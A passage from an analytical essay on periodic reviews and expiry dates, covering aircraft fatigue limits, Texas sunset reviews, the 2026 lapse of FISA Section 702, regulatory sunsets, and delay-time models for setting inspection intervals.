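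Inspecting more often would not solve this, so the FAA required manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for each affected model. This is the number of flights or flight hours up to which they have shown that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely. They must support it with tests, analysis and, if available, experience from the most heavily used aircraft. If the evidence for a model covers 60,000 flights, for example, an aircraft of that model must stop flying at 60,000, even if inspectors have found nothing wrong with it. Anyone who wants to fly it beyond that limit must produce new evidence for a higher one.

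The rule covers models with 4,198 aircraft on the US register, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Finalizes Rule to Prevent Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010). The FAA expected it to force only one of them into retirement in 20 years. The main benefit it counted was that engineers could plan repairs in advance instead of responding to emergency orders. It estimated the benefits at $4.8 million in present value and the cost at $3.6 million. The cost was low partly because the FAA had dropped a proposal to make manufacturers evaluate most repairs and modifications for widespread fatigue damage. FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011, last updated July 2026) says the limit applies to the structure that a fleet has in common. An aircraft with an unusual repair history could therefore be weaker than its limit suggests, and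 other rules have to cover that risk.

### The recertification that NASA avoided

The Space Shuttle had no such limit when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) did not consider the shuttle inherently unsafe, but recommended that NASA recertify its materials, components, subsystems and the whole vehicle before flying it beyond 2010. The board had found that heat-resistant panels were losing mass and that NASA had put off investigating signs of corrosion. NASA had also reviewed the shuttle ten years after the Challenger accident, but the board thought the review lacked rigour and, above all, had failed to connect its findings about separate parts.

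The deadline was based more on politics than on the shuttle's physical condition. The Space Review's *The decision to retire the Space Shuttle*, written just before the last landing, explains that NASA had changed the planned retirement date several times for reasons other than the shuttle's condition. In 2001, for example, NASA officials moved the date from 2012 to 2020 after the government cancelled the X-33, which was supposed to lead to a successor. The board chose 2010 because it expected the International Space Station to be finished by then. It wanted the deadline to stop NASA and the government from extending the shuttle's life without a formal evaluation.

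Some board members expected NASA to struggle with the test. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said the shuttle "may not pass, or it may be too expensive", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. In January 2004, President George W. Bush announced that the shuttle would retire once the station was complete, which NASA planned for 2010. According to The Space Review, the board's recommendation probably influenced him, but he also needed the money for other space plans.

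The shuttle therefore provides no evidence of what a recertification would have found. It does suggest that an expensive test with a firm date can prompt a decision that officials have been postponing. But the promise of retirement reduced the pressure to carry out the examination, and retirement dates can slip. Delays kept the shuttle flying until July 2011, slightly past the board's deadline.

### Teams and changing jobs

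The Columbia board made separate recommendations for fixing NASA's culture, including an independent engineering authority, because it did not expect recertification to do this and thought that NASA's vigilance after the accident would fade. It admitted that nobody had worked out how to check whether NASA had made these less tangible changes. Engineers can measure how much mass a panel has lost, but they have no equivalent test of whether people still speak up at meetings.

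Medical boards face the same difficulty because they certify individuals. A clinic with five doctors might rely on a nurse to call every patient with an abnormal test result. If she retires and the clinic buys new software, each doctor may come to assume that someone else makes the calls. All five could still pass ABIM's examination with high scores, since each knows what an abnormal result means. British appraisers would be more likely to find out, through a complaint or a report of a significant event, but only if somebody notices the missing calls, and by then a patient may have come to harm.

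A retest can also stop matching the job. In *Medical knowledge decline*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that physician assistants, who treat patients alongside doctors, lose knowledge mainly in the areas they rarely use. If so, a broad examination will detect a decline that may not affect the patients they see. A doctor who now spends half the week supervising others or checking a computer's recommendations may get no questions about either task. Boards can revise their questions as medicine changes, but somebody has to look at an individual's work to learn how it has changed.

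## Do sunset clauses force a real second look?

A doctor whose certificate runs out has to pass a test to renew it, but supporters of a law or agency that reaches its sunset date only have to win a vote. A permanent law stays in force until both chambers of the legislature agree to repeal it. A law with a sunset clause expires unless both chambers agree to renew it, so either one can end the law by ignoring the renewal bill.

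A sunset clause forced the US Congress to reconsider a surveillance power in 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to renew it until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The power expired a week later, whereas a permanent one would have stayed in force despite the Senate's vote.

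A sunset clause clearly helps a law's opponents, but it may not make legislators examine the law properly. They can renew the law without reading it or use the deadline to bargain over something else.

### From Jefferson to Colorado

Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years. He thought that one generation had no right to bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later. He expected the objection that the next generation could repeal the laws it disliked, but didn't think this was equivalent, because factions and corrupt representatives could block a repeal that the majority wanted. Madison answered that regular expiry would unsettle property rights that depended on the laws, and would start a fierce struggle each time.

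The political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the idea in *The End of Liberalism* (1969), which proposed that laws creating agencies lapse after five to ten years. Lowi worried that agencies made policy by bargaining with the organised groups they were supposed to regulate. This is a political version of slow drift, since a regulator can grow closer to an industry over many years without a scandal to prompt legislators to intervene.

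Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. Richard Kearney, who surveyed the states for *Public Administration Review* in 1990, found that 36 had adopted such laws by 1981 and about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few agencies.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas adopted its sunset process in 1977 and has kept it. State law sets a date on which an agency will close unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review by 2037, an average of 22 every two years.

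Each round takes almost two years. For the 2027 legislative session, the agencies' self-evaluations were due online in September 2025. In these reports, each agency describes its work, gives performance figures and suggests what might need to change. The commission's staff then investigate, partly by talking in confidence to people who deal with the agency, and publish their recommendations. The agency responds at a public hearing, where anyone may testify. The commission, made up of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, votes on what to recommend at a later meeting.

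A bill to continue the agency then goes through both chambers like any other, and the governor can veto it. If no bill becomes law, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

Independent staff therefore do much more of the work than in a nuclear plant's periodic safety review, which is largely a self-assessment. Staff first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. They then answer questions set by law, such as whether the agency duplicates another's work, how promptly it deals with complaints and, if it uses AI systems, how it oversees them. If the agency is a regulator, they also ask whether its performance targets suit its mission. This last question helps find slow drift, because an agency can meet every target for years while the targets become less relevant.

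### Few closures, many changes

By September 2025, the commission had reviewed 603 agencies and programmes. The legislature had abolished 42 of them (7%) and merged 54 (9%). Most reviews change how an agency works. By the commission's count, the legislature has adopted 80% of its recommendations for new legislation since 2001. In 2025 the legislature adopted 76% of the funding and legislative recommendations. The commission's figure for 2023 was 95%.

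These figures come from the commission whose usefulness they are supposed to prove. The adoption rate is also a poor measure of quality, because ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators, who can avoid recommending anything their colleagues would reject. The commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985. The latest addition, about $135 million over five years, depends almost entirely on a forecast by its staff that the prison system will save money by placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner.

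Some individual findings are more persuasive. In 2018–19, staff found that Texas was still regulating alcohol under laws that had hardly changed since 1935. The legislature cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36. But Texas had already had its sunset process for about 40 years, so a fixed date hadn't been enough to prompt this change earlier.

The 2020–21 review of the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation found a clear case of slow drift. Over several decades the legislature had given the department one new or troubled programme after another, until it struggled to take on more without its service to licence holders getting worse. No single transfer had been large enough to cause alarm. The legislature responded to the review by abolishing 29 licences.

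Four years later, in 2025, the legislature gave the same department the state lottery. A sunset review had criticised the Texas Lottery Commission as passive, and the legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued it, so the commission closed on 1 September. The closure may not show that automatic expiry works. Legislators were also angry about a 2023 jackpot that one group had won by buying nearly every combination of numbers, and the sunset date may only have given them a convenient way to respond. The lottery now expires in September 2029 unless the legislature renews it.

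Critics also object that politicians can use the threat of closure as leverage. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, though hardly anyone wanted licensing to end. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, had threatened to force a special session unless the House passed unrelated bills he wanted. The governor called the session, and legislators then renewed the board.

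Independent research on occupational licensing suggests that sunset clauses rarely lead states to abolish it. In the *Monthly Labor Review* in 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, although many states had sunset reviews. Licence holders attend the hearings because they gain a lot from keeping competitors out, while their customers mostly stay away because each loses only a little.

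Texas has done better than this recently. In the two sessions before 2025 it abolished 68 types of licence, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. But most were in low-risk fields, such as guard dog training and cemetery brokerage, and the average of about 1,500 holders per type suggests that few covered a large profession.

### A surveillance power expires

Section 702 is a harder test because both sides care about the outcome. The agencies had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, and also collected messages that Americans had exchanged with those targets. FBI agents could search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that debate intensifies as each expiry date approaches, and that Congress has generally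 used renewals to amend the law:

| Date | What Congress did | Change to the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Created Section 702 with an expiry date | – |
| 2012 | Renewed it for five years | No substantial change |
| January 2018 | Renewed it for six years | New rules on searches for Americans' messages |
| December 2023 | Extended it for four months | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Stricter rules on searches, wider collection |
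| April 2026 | Extended it twice, to 30 April and then 12 June | None |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it expire | Automatic repeal |

The 2024 renewal tightened some surveillance rules and loosened others. Congress required better training and more oversight of FBI searches, and banned the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target. But it let agencies collect information about drug trafficking, and widened the range of companies that had to help them. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the government could now demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

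CyberScoop reports that supporters of the 2024 law count 56 changes in it, while IAPP's *FISA Section 702's Reauthorization Era* describes it as a renewal with very few changes to the text. The FBI's own figures are better evidence of whether the changes mattered than a count of amendments. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its procedures before the 2024 law, though perhaps partly because it knew a renewal was coming. Goitein adds that the FBI did not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

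The approaching expiry date therefore seems to have led to some real restrictions. Reformers had less success with their main demand, a warrant requirement. Attempts to renew the law for 18 months and for five years failed in April 2026. The House's final bill then included monthly reviews of FBI searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but no warrant requirement. It also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, a measure unrelated to surveillance.

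Other disputes contributed heavily to the lapse. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence, was due to take over. Trump tied his support to an election bill. A last attempt to extend the law failed in the House, 198–218. The campaign group EPIC instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Both explanations may be right, but a dispute over an appointment is little evidence of whether Congress thought the programme had become worse.

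The lapse had a limited immediate effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue under existing court orders until they expire. The court approved the last order in March 2026, so it expires around 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he feared that companies might start refusing to cooperate.

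This grace period makes expiry safer, because a political accident does not immediately end a programme that many officials consider vital. It also weakens the pressure to decide, since legislators could let the deadline pass in June knowing that little would happen for nine months.

In November, some supporters of Section 702 wanted to add its renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that this would save the programme from a new Democratic majority that would probably reform it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, made a similar prediction while arguing for a quick renewal. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. If they add the renewal to the bill, members will have to accept it or vote against funding for the armed forces, and Congress will have renewed the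 power without a separate vote.

An informed vote also depends on someone investigating the programme beforehand. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, published a detailed study in 2023, in time for the next renewal. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, which left it without a quorum. The sunset date stayed in the law, but Congress had lost one of its best sources of evidence about the programme.

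An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that Congress should make Section 702 permanent and amend it when necessary. That would end the repeated crises over renewal and spare intelligence agencies some uncertainty. But supporters of the programme would have little reason to negotiate, since they could keep the whole law by blocking amendments.

### Asking voters about the whole constitution

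Fourteen American states regularly ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the entire state constitution. Michigan asks every 16 years, and voters there rejected a convention in 1978, 1994, 2010 and November 2026. With 16% of the 2026 votes counted, 75.6% were against, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). In 2010, 66.6% voted against.

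A mandatory periodic vote on whether to call a constitutional convention has a much wider scope than most sunset clauses, but a different default. If the majority votes no, the constitution stays in force, so opponents of change have the easier task. Even if voters approve a convention, they can reject whatever it proposes.

Voters also get the question without a thorough assessment of how the constitution is working. Michigan's Senate Fiscal Agency explained the proposal and its possible effects, but nobody had to carry out an investigation like the Texas staff's. CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention* (2026) summarises the arguments from the agency's analysis. Supporters wanted a simpler and more transparent document. Opponents thought the existing one had adapted well through individual amendments, and feared that lobbyists would use a convention to undo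 changes voters had approved.

New Yorkers heard similar warnings before they rejected a convention in 2017. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports that unions, environmental groups and politicians from both main parties opposed it. A voter may dislike parts of the constitution and still vote no to protect the rest, so the result is weak evidence about whether anything has deteriorated.

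The way officials count the votes can matter as much as the date. To call a convention, Michigan once required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so skipping the convention question had the same effect as voting no. In 1960 voters changed the requirement to a majority of those who answered the question. The next vote, in April 1961, produced the convention that wrote the state's present constitution. No automatic question in any state has led to a convention since Rhode Island's in 1986.

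### When expiry removes a safeguard

Expiry can protect people from a power that has outlived its purpose, but it can also end a protection without anyone deciding that it is no longer needed. A federal programme used to let inspectors check whether plants holding dangerous chemicals were secure against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it. One senator objected to the fast procedure needed to pass the bill in time, so the programme lapsed and inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites.

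The expiry of Section 702 had a similar side effect, because the sunset clause covered all of Title VII of the surveillance act, including sections that required a court order before agencies could target Americans abroad for foreign intelligence. Before 2008, agencies could often do this with only the attorney general's approval. Privacy campaigners who welcomed the expiry therefore also lost a protection they would presumably have wanted to keep.

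In April 2025 President Trump extended the use of expiry dates to safety and energy rules through an executive order on "zero-based regulatory budgeting". It required ten agencies, including the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and FERC, to insert conditional sunset dates into many of their regulations. The rules expire after a year unless the agency asks for public comment and decides to extend them. The order was meant to make agencies justify old rules again. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025), the order exempts permitting systems and new rules that the White House budget office considers deregulatory.

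The agencies have got to different stages:

| Agency | What it has done | When rules expire |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Put sunset dates on 53 regulations, then removed one after an objection | 5 December 2026 unless extended |
| NRC | Put sunset dates on selected regulations, dropping one provision after an objection | 8 January 2027 unless extended |
| Department of Energy | Withdrew its immediate rule in July 2026 but kept an identical proposal | No date yet |

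So far the agencies seem to have picked mostly minor or outdated rules. Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations*, for example, lists provisions that FERC no longer needs because the policies behind them have ended. Removing these rules is reasonable, and the objections show that members of the public can still stop some expiries at the start.

Other rules on the lists are more important. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reported that the NRC wanted an expiry date for its 2009 rule on aircraft impacts, which requires applicants to show that a new reactor's core would stay cool, or its containment intact, after a large airliner hit it. A brief item on an aviation website, *NRC Sets April 2027 Sunset Date for Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule*, says the NRC has since finalised a date of 8 April 2027.

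The Department of Energy's list covers 21 sets of rules, including its procedures for research misconduct and its protection for contractors' employees who report dangers. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) describes one commenter's objection that any of these rules could expire even if the department never held the promised consultation. An agency normally has to give reasons for repealing a rule, and a court can overturn the decision if the reasons are bad. Under automatic expiry, an agency that wants to get rid of a rule, or is too busy to defend it, might be able to let it lapse without giving reasons.

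Losses of this kind could themselves become slow drift. Suppose an agency has 200 useful rules that expire every five years, and it accidentally loses 2% of them in each round. It loses only four rules in the first round, which few people may notice. After 20 years it has lost about 16 (200 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 184), but no single round's loss was big enough to cause an inquiry.

### Reviews with and without automatic expiry

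An expiry date creates a consequence for ignoring a finding, which the reviews of Oroville Dam lacked. Texas agencies have a stronger reason to respond than the dam's owner had, because the legislature has to pass a bill to keep them open and can add reforms to it.

A sunset clause sets an expiry date but doesn't guarantee a real review. After the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, the British Parliament passed emergency terrorism powers that would lapse after six months unless renewed. Parliament repeatedly renewed or re-enacted them until it replaced them with a permanent act in 2000. Frequent votes can become routine. In Texas, by contrast, staff must examine whether an agency is needed and publish their findings before legislators vote.

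The threat of closure is also least convincing for the bodies that people most depend on. No one expected Texas to stop licensing doctors in 2017, so the deadline did not make legislators think harder about how well the medical board worked, and only made the board useful as a bargaining chip.

Texas offers a way to measure how much the threat of abolition adds to a sunset review. Its river authorities and some agencies created by the state constitution go through sunset reviews but cannot be abolished by them. Researchers could compare how many recommendations these bodies and the agencies that can be abolished each carry out. They would have to allow for differences in size and in the kind of recommendation, but the same staff review both groups.

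Until somebody does this, the choice of default has to depend mainly on what would happen if everyone neglected the review. Suppose 100 safety rules are due for review, and ten are obsolete and cost $5 million a year each, while the other 90 each prevent $2 million a year in harm. Letting them all expire would save $50 million a year but give up $180 million in protection. It would be better to keep the rules in force and penalize the agency instead, for instance by withholding part of its budget until it publishes the review. Legislators might reasonably decide that an intrusive emergency power is riskier to keep than to lose, and let it lapse if nobody reviews it.

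## How often should a review come, and how good must it be?

Texas typically reviews an agency every 12 years, British doctors revalidate every five, and a nuclear plant normally has a periodic safety review (PSR) every ten. The best interval depends on how long a problem takes to become dangerous and on how many problems each review finds.

### Why nuclear plants use ten years

The IAEA defends the ten-year interval by listing what is likely to change in that time. Safety standards and scientific knowledge change, and operators may learn from an accident elsewhere. The plant ages and its modifications accumulate. Experienced staff leave, managers reorganise, and a town or factory may be built nearby.

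If operators waited much longer than ten years, they could find important problems too late and lose the direct knowledge that people gained in the last review. With a ten-year interval, an engineer who first works on a PSR at 35 can help with two more by 55. With a 20-year interval, the same engineer would be 55 at the second review, and many older colleagues from the first would have retired.

The IAEA also advises against tying the interval to refuelling. Some new designs run for many years on one load of fuel, or let the operator replace a whole reactor module, but the rest of the plant still ages.

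These are good reasons for a review about once a decade, though they would support one every eight or 12 years almost as well. They also don't show what share of problems a ten-year review will catch in time, but maintenance engineers have a simple model for estimating that.

### The delay-time model

In the delay time model of maintenance, a defect first becomes detectable, for example because a machine starts to vibrate or overheat, and causes a failure some time later. A review can prevent the failure only if it takes place during this delay. The maintenance researcher A. H. Christer proposed the idea in the 1970s for building maintenance, and Christer and Waller (1984) extended it to industrial plant in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*.

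Researchers can estimate typical delays by questioning the engineers. Redmond's thesis *Delay Time Analysis in Maintenance* (1997), supervised by Christer, describes asking after a breakdown how long ago someone could first have noticed the defect. If an inspector finds a defect before it causes a breakdown, the researcher also asks how much longer it would have taken to cause one. Both groups are needed because defects with short delays are more likely to end in a breakdown, so breakdowns alone would make the typical delay look too short.

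The simplest version assumes that a defect is equally likely to cause a failure in any year, however long it has been there. The delay then follows an exponential distribution. If the average delay is *m* years, the chance that a defect has not yet caused a failure after *x* years is e^(−x/m). Redmond reports that this distribution has fitted the data acceptably in several cases.

Now suppose reviewers come every *T* years and find every detectable defect. A defect is equally likely to appear at any time between two reviews. If it appears *x* years before the next one, it has a chance of 1 − e^(−x/m) of causing a failure first. Averaging this over all values of *x* from 0 to *T* gives the chance *b* that a defect causes a failure before anyone discovers it:

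b = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

With an average delay of 20 years and a review every ten, *b* is 21%. About a fifth of defects therefore appear and cause a failure between two reviews, even when the reviewers never miss anything.

The 20-year average delay is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Perfect ten-year reviews would be too late for 57% of defects if the average delay were five years, but for only 9% if it were 50 years.

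### When reviewers miss things

Reviewers miss things. Wang's textbook chapter *Delay Time Modelling* reports that almost none of the case studies using this model supported the assumption of perfect inspections. The model therefore needs a detection probability, *r*, the chance that one review finds a defect that is present and detectable.

A defect can now cause a failure in two ways. It may do so before the first review, with probability *b*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *b*, it is still there when the reviewers arrive, and they miss it with probability 1 − *r*. Let *Q* be the chance that a defect they have just missed goes on to cause a failure before a later review finds it. The total chance of failure before discovery is:

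b + (1 − b)(1 − r)Q

To find *Q*, consider the next *T* years. The defect causes a failure in that time with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−T/m). If it doesn't, and the reviewers miss it again, it is back where it started, because the model assumes that an old defect is no closer to causing a failure than a new one. So *Q* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*Q*, which rearranges to:

Q = q / [1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)]

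The table shows the results for an average delay of 20 years. The last column assumes that reviewers always find half of all defects and never find the other half, for a reason discussed below.

| Years between reviews | Perfect reviews | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | Half of defects always missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 14% | 28% | 56% |
| 10 | 21% | 25% | 44% | 61% |
| 20 | 37% | 41% | 61% | 68% |

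*Share of defects that cause a failure before anyone finds them*

If ten-year reviews find 50% of the defects present, 44% of defects end in failure. Halving the interval to five years cuts this to 28%. Keeping the ten-year interval but raising the detection rate to 90% cuts it to 25%.

The same formula helps an institution decide how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose it can afford either one thorough review per decade that finds 90% of defects or two cheaper reviews five years apart. The cheaper reviews lead to fewer failures only if each finds more than about 56% of the defects. That may be realistic for visible damage, but a cheaper review is more likely to rely on the last report, so its mistakes may not be independent of earlier ones.

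### Shared blind spots

The figures for *r* = 0.5 assume that each review has an independent chance of finding a defect. This is wrong if the reviews share a blind spot, as the ultrasonic inspections of French reactor pipes did. In Wang's example, a car's exhaust support bracket is rusting through, and the driver gets almost no warning before the exhaust falls off because drivers don't normally look under the car. A mechanic could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. Checking the car twice as often would not help if the driver still never looked underneath.

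In the last column of the table, half of all defects lie in a shared blind spot and reviewers always find the others. On average, a review still finds half of new defects, the same as when *r* = 0.5, but with a review every ten years, 61% of defects end in failure rather than 44%. More frequent reviews barely help, since even with a review every day, at least 50% of defects would end in failure.

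Changing what reviewers look at helps much more. Suppose two methods each find all the defects the other misses. If reviews take place every ten years and alternate between the methods, each kind of defect gets a perfect review every 20 years, and 37% of defects end in failure. With the same number of reviews using only one method, 61% would end in failure. Real methods rarely complement each other this well, but bringing in a team with different training or having reviewers work from the original records would still help.

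Repeated misses can be evidence of a shared blind spot. If eight independent reviews each have a 50% chance of finding an existing defect, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. So when eight reviews miss the same defect, as eight reports on Oroville Dam missed significant safety problems, a shared blind spot is a more plausible explanation than bad luck.

The reviews may have been independent but poor, since eight such reviews, each with a 0.1 probability of detecting a defect, would all miss it 43% of the time. Investigators also tend to study structures that have failed. Among 2,560 dams with a serious defect, about ten would pass eight fairly good reviews by chance, and those dams would be more likely to fail and become case studies. At Oroville, though, the copying between reports is direct evidence that the reviews were not independent.

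### Why not review every year?

Each review costs money and takes people away from other work. In one of Redmond's numerical examples, a new defect arises every two months on average, and the average delay is five months. (His units are arbitrary, so I've called them months and thousands of pounds.) An inspection costs £300 and stops work for half a month. Repairing a defect costs £200 if an inspector finds it and £500 if it causes a breakdown.

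With perfect inspections, the cheapest interval is 5.1 months, at about £196 a month. Monthly inspections would cost about £276 a month, more than the £250 a month for repairing breakdowns without any inspections. If inspectors found only 70% of defects, the best interval would fall to 4.7 months.

The cheapest interval depends heavily on the cost of a failure. If a breakdown cost £5,000 instead of £500, the cheapest interval would be about 0.7 months. A nuclear accident costs vastly more than a PSR, which by itself would justify very frequent reviews. But a PSR can take up to three years, and EDF has up to six years after a reactor's outage to finish the resulting improvements. With a five-year interval, EDF could start the next review before it had fixed the problems from the last.

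Reviews can also do harm. *A delay time model with imperfect and failure-inducing inspections* (Flage, 2014) adds two risks to the model: an inspection may cause a failure, or it may identify a sound system as defective. More frequent reviews produce more false alarms. If inspectors wrongly flag 1% of 1,000 sound parts at each visit, one visit produces about ten false alarms, and annual visits produce about 100 over a decade. Someone has to investigate them all, and staff may start to take real findings less seriously.

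One compromise is to schedule each review based on what the last one found. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) models a system in which the time until the next inspection depends on how much deterioration the last one found. In its example, the first inspection comes after 3,000 hours, and later ones must be at least 1,000 hours apart. This concentrates effort on systems that are visibly getting worse. It doesn't help with deterioration that inspectors fail to detect, because they have no reason to return early.

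### The rule for aircraft cracks

Aircraft engineers often know enough about a crack to calculate the inspection interval. The FAA's *AC 91-82A* (2011), its guidance on managing metal fatigue in aircraft already in service, bases the interval on how long a crack takes to grow from its detectable size to its critical size. The detectable size is the smallest that an average inspector can reliably find with the chosen method. At the critical size, the structure has only the minimum strength that the rules require. Engineers calculate the growth time and divide it by at least two to get the interval.

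For example, suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical size. With a safety factor of two, inspectors must look at least every 6,000 flights, which gives them at least two chances to find it. If each inspection has an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, two inspections will both miss it only 1% of the time. If the chance is 50%, both will miss it 25% of the time, so the safety factor works well only if the inspections are good.

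The margin also allows for errors in the calculation. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, a section of an online fatigue and fracture handbook, explains that a structure must survive longer than the planned inspection interval because cracks in service may not grow as analyses and laboratory tests predict.

Sometimes no practical interval is short enough. If a crack would become critical too soon after it becomes detectable, the FAA advises engineers to look for a more sensitive inspection method, or else to replace or modify the part. It also warns that inspections never find every crack and mechanics can damage fastener holes when they remove fasteners to look inside.

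The same method could set the interval for some kinds of slow drift. The public laboratory in the earlier example can process 1,000 samples a day and loses 3% of its capacity each year. If ordinary variation hides any loss smaller than 5%, the decline becomes detectable after about 1.7 years. If the public needs at least 800 samples a day, a shortage begins after about 7.3 years. The gap is 5.6 years, so the laboratory needs a check at least every 2.8 years, which is half the gap. A ten-year review could come well after the shortage began.

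Most institutions can't do this calculation for their most important qualities, such as staff judgement or willingness to report mistakes, because they don't know how fast these are declining or at what point the decline becomes dangerous. They can at least write down their assumptions about both and correct them after each review.

### Drift that speeds up

The simple delay-time model assumes that new defects appear at a constant rate and that old ones are no more dangerous than new ones. Redmond acknowledges that it leaves out system ageing, and Wang notes that an older system may develop defects more often. If defects appeared twice as often in an old plant, the percentages in the table would stay the same but the number of failures would double.

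Defects may also get worse before an inspection finds them. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) lets the rate of new defects change over time and uses a defect's age at inspection as a rough measure of its severity. If defects appeared at a constant rate and inspections took place every ten years, the average new defect would be five years old when inspected. Some might already be much more expensive to repair, even if none had caused a failure.

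When drift speeds up, the last review is a poor guide to the next. If a laboratory has lost 1% of its capacity by one review and the loss doubles every two years, it will have lost 32% by the next review ten years later. Reviewers who expected it to lose another 1% per decade would have predicted a total loss of only 2%.

Aircraft cracks can speed up in a similar way. If one part of a structure breaks, a neighbouring part takes over its load, and any crack there grows faster. On an older aircraft, that crack is probably already longer, so less time remains before it becomes critical. The FAA therefore limits how long engineers may rely on an inspection interval before they must adjust it. An interval of 6,000 flights gives inspectors two chances to find a crack that takes 12,000 flights to become critical. If the growth time fell to 8,000 flights, they would have only one chance to find a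 crack that became detectable soon after an inspection.

A working group reported to the FAA in 2023 that cracks affect each other mainly late in an aircraft's life. Four airlines in the group wanted more detail on setting inspection intervals in the FAA's general guidance on fatigue, and the FAA supported them. Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers objected that this went beyond the group's task, and the group did not recommend the change.

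### Preparing for the reviewers

The delay-time model treats the detection probability as fixed, but people, unlike cracks, can hide problems from an inspector. Managers who know when reviewers will arrive may tidy the records, postpone awkward reports or put their best staff on duty, much as doctors study before a recertification examination.

A fixed review date does some good if it prompts staff to repair a faulty pump the week before. But if they only hide the fault, reviewers are less likely to find it. In the example with a 20-year average delay, ten-year reviews that find 90% of defects leave 25% to end in failure. If an institution switched to five-year reviews and its staff became so practised at preparing for them that reviewers found only half of the defects, the share would rise to 28%, even though the institution was paying for twice as many reviews.

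Reviewers can make concealment harder without giving up the fixed date. They could announce when the review will start but choose at random which sites, files and shifts to examine, and reveal the selection only when they arrive. They could also ask for records from midway between reviews, when staff had less reason to prepare.

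## Is continuous oversight a better check than a fixed date?

Managers would find it harder to prepare for inspectors who work at the plant every day than for reviewers who come once a decade. The United States relies on such inspectors to oversee its 94 operating reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require a periodic safety review (PSR).

### How American oversight works

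The NRC explains its reasoning in *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (May 2026). A plant's licensing basis, the requirements it must meet, changes throughout the life of its licence. If research or an incident elsewhere reveals a problem, the agency can issue an order without waiting for a scheduled review. It can also write a new regulation, though that typically takes several years. Operators may make some changes to their plants without asking first, but they must report them at least every two years, and inspectors check a sample.

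Since 2000, the NRC has combined its inspectors' findings with performance figures that the operators report. It reviews every plant each quarter and sends more inspectors to the ones that do badly.

The nearest thing to a fixed date in US nuclear regulation is the end of a reactor's licence. A first licence lasts up to 40 years, a term Congress chose for economic and antitrust reasons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can then renew it for 20 years at a time. The renewal review focuses on ageing in long-lived parts that don't move, such as the reactor vessel and piping. The NRC leaves out most other safety issues because it thinks it should deal with them straight away, not at renewal. That is sensible, but it means the review skips much of what a periodic safety review covers, including staffing and how the whole design compares with today's standards.

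Under the "backfitting" rule, NRC staff must also show in a formal review that a new requirement is justified before the agency imposes it on an existing plant. In a PSR, the operator must instead explain why it is not making an improvement. The American rule protects operators from expensive changes that would do little good, but it also lets an old plant fall short of a newer standard for decades without anybody having to give a reason.

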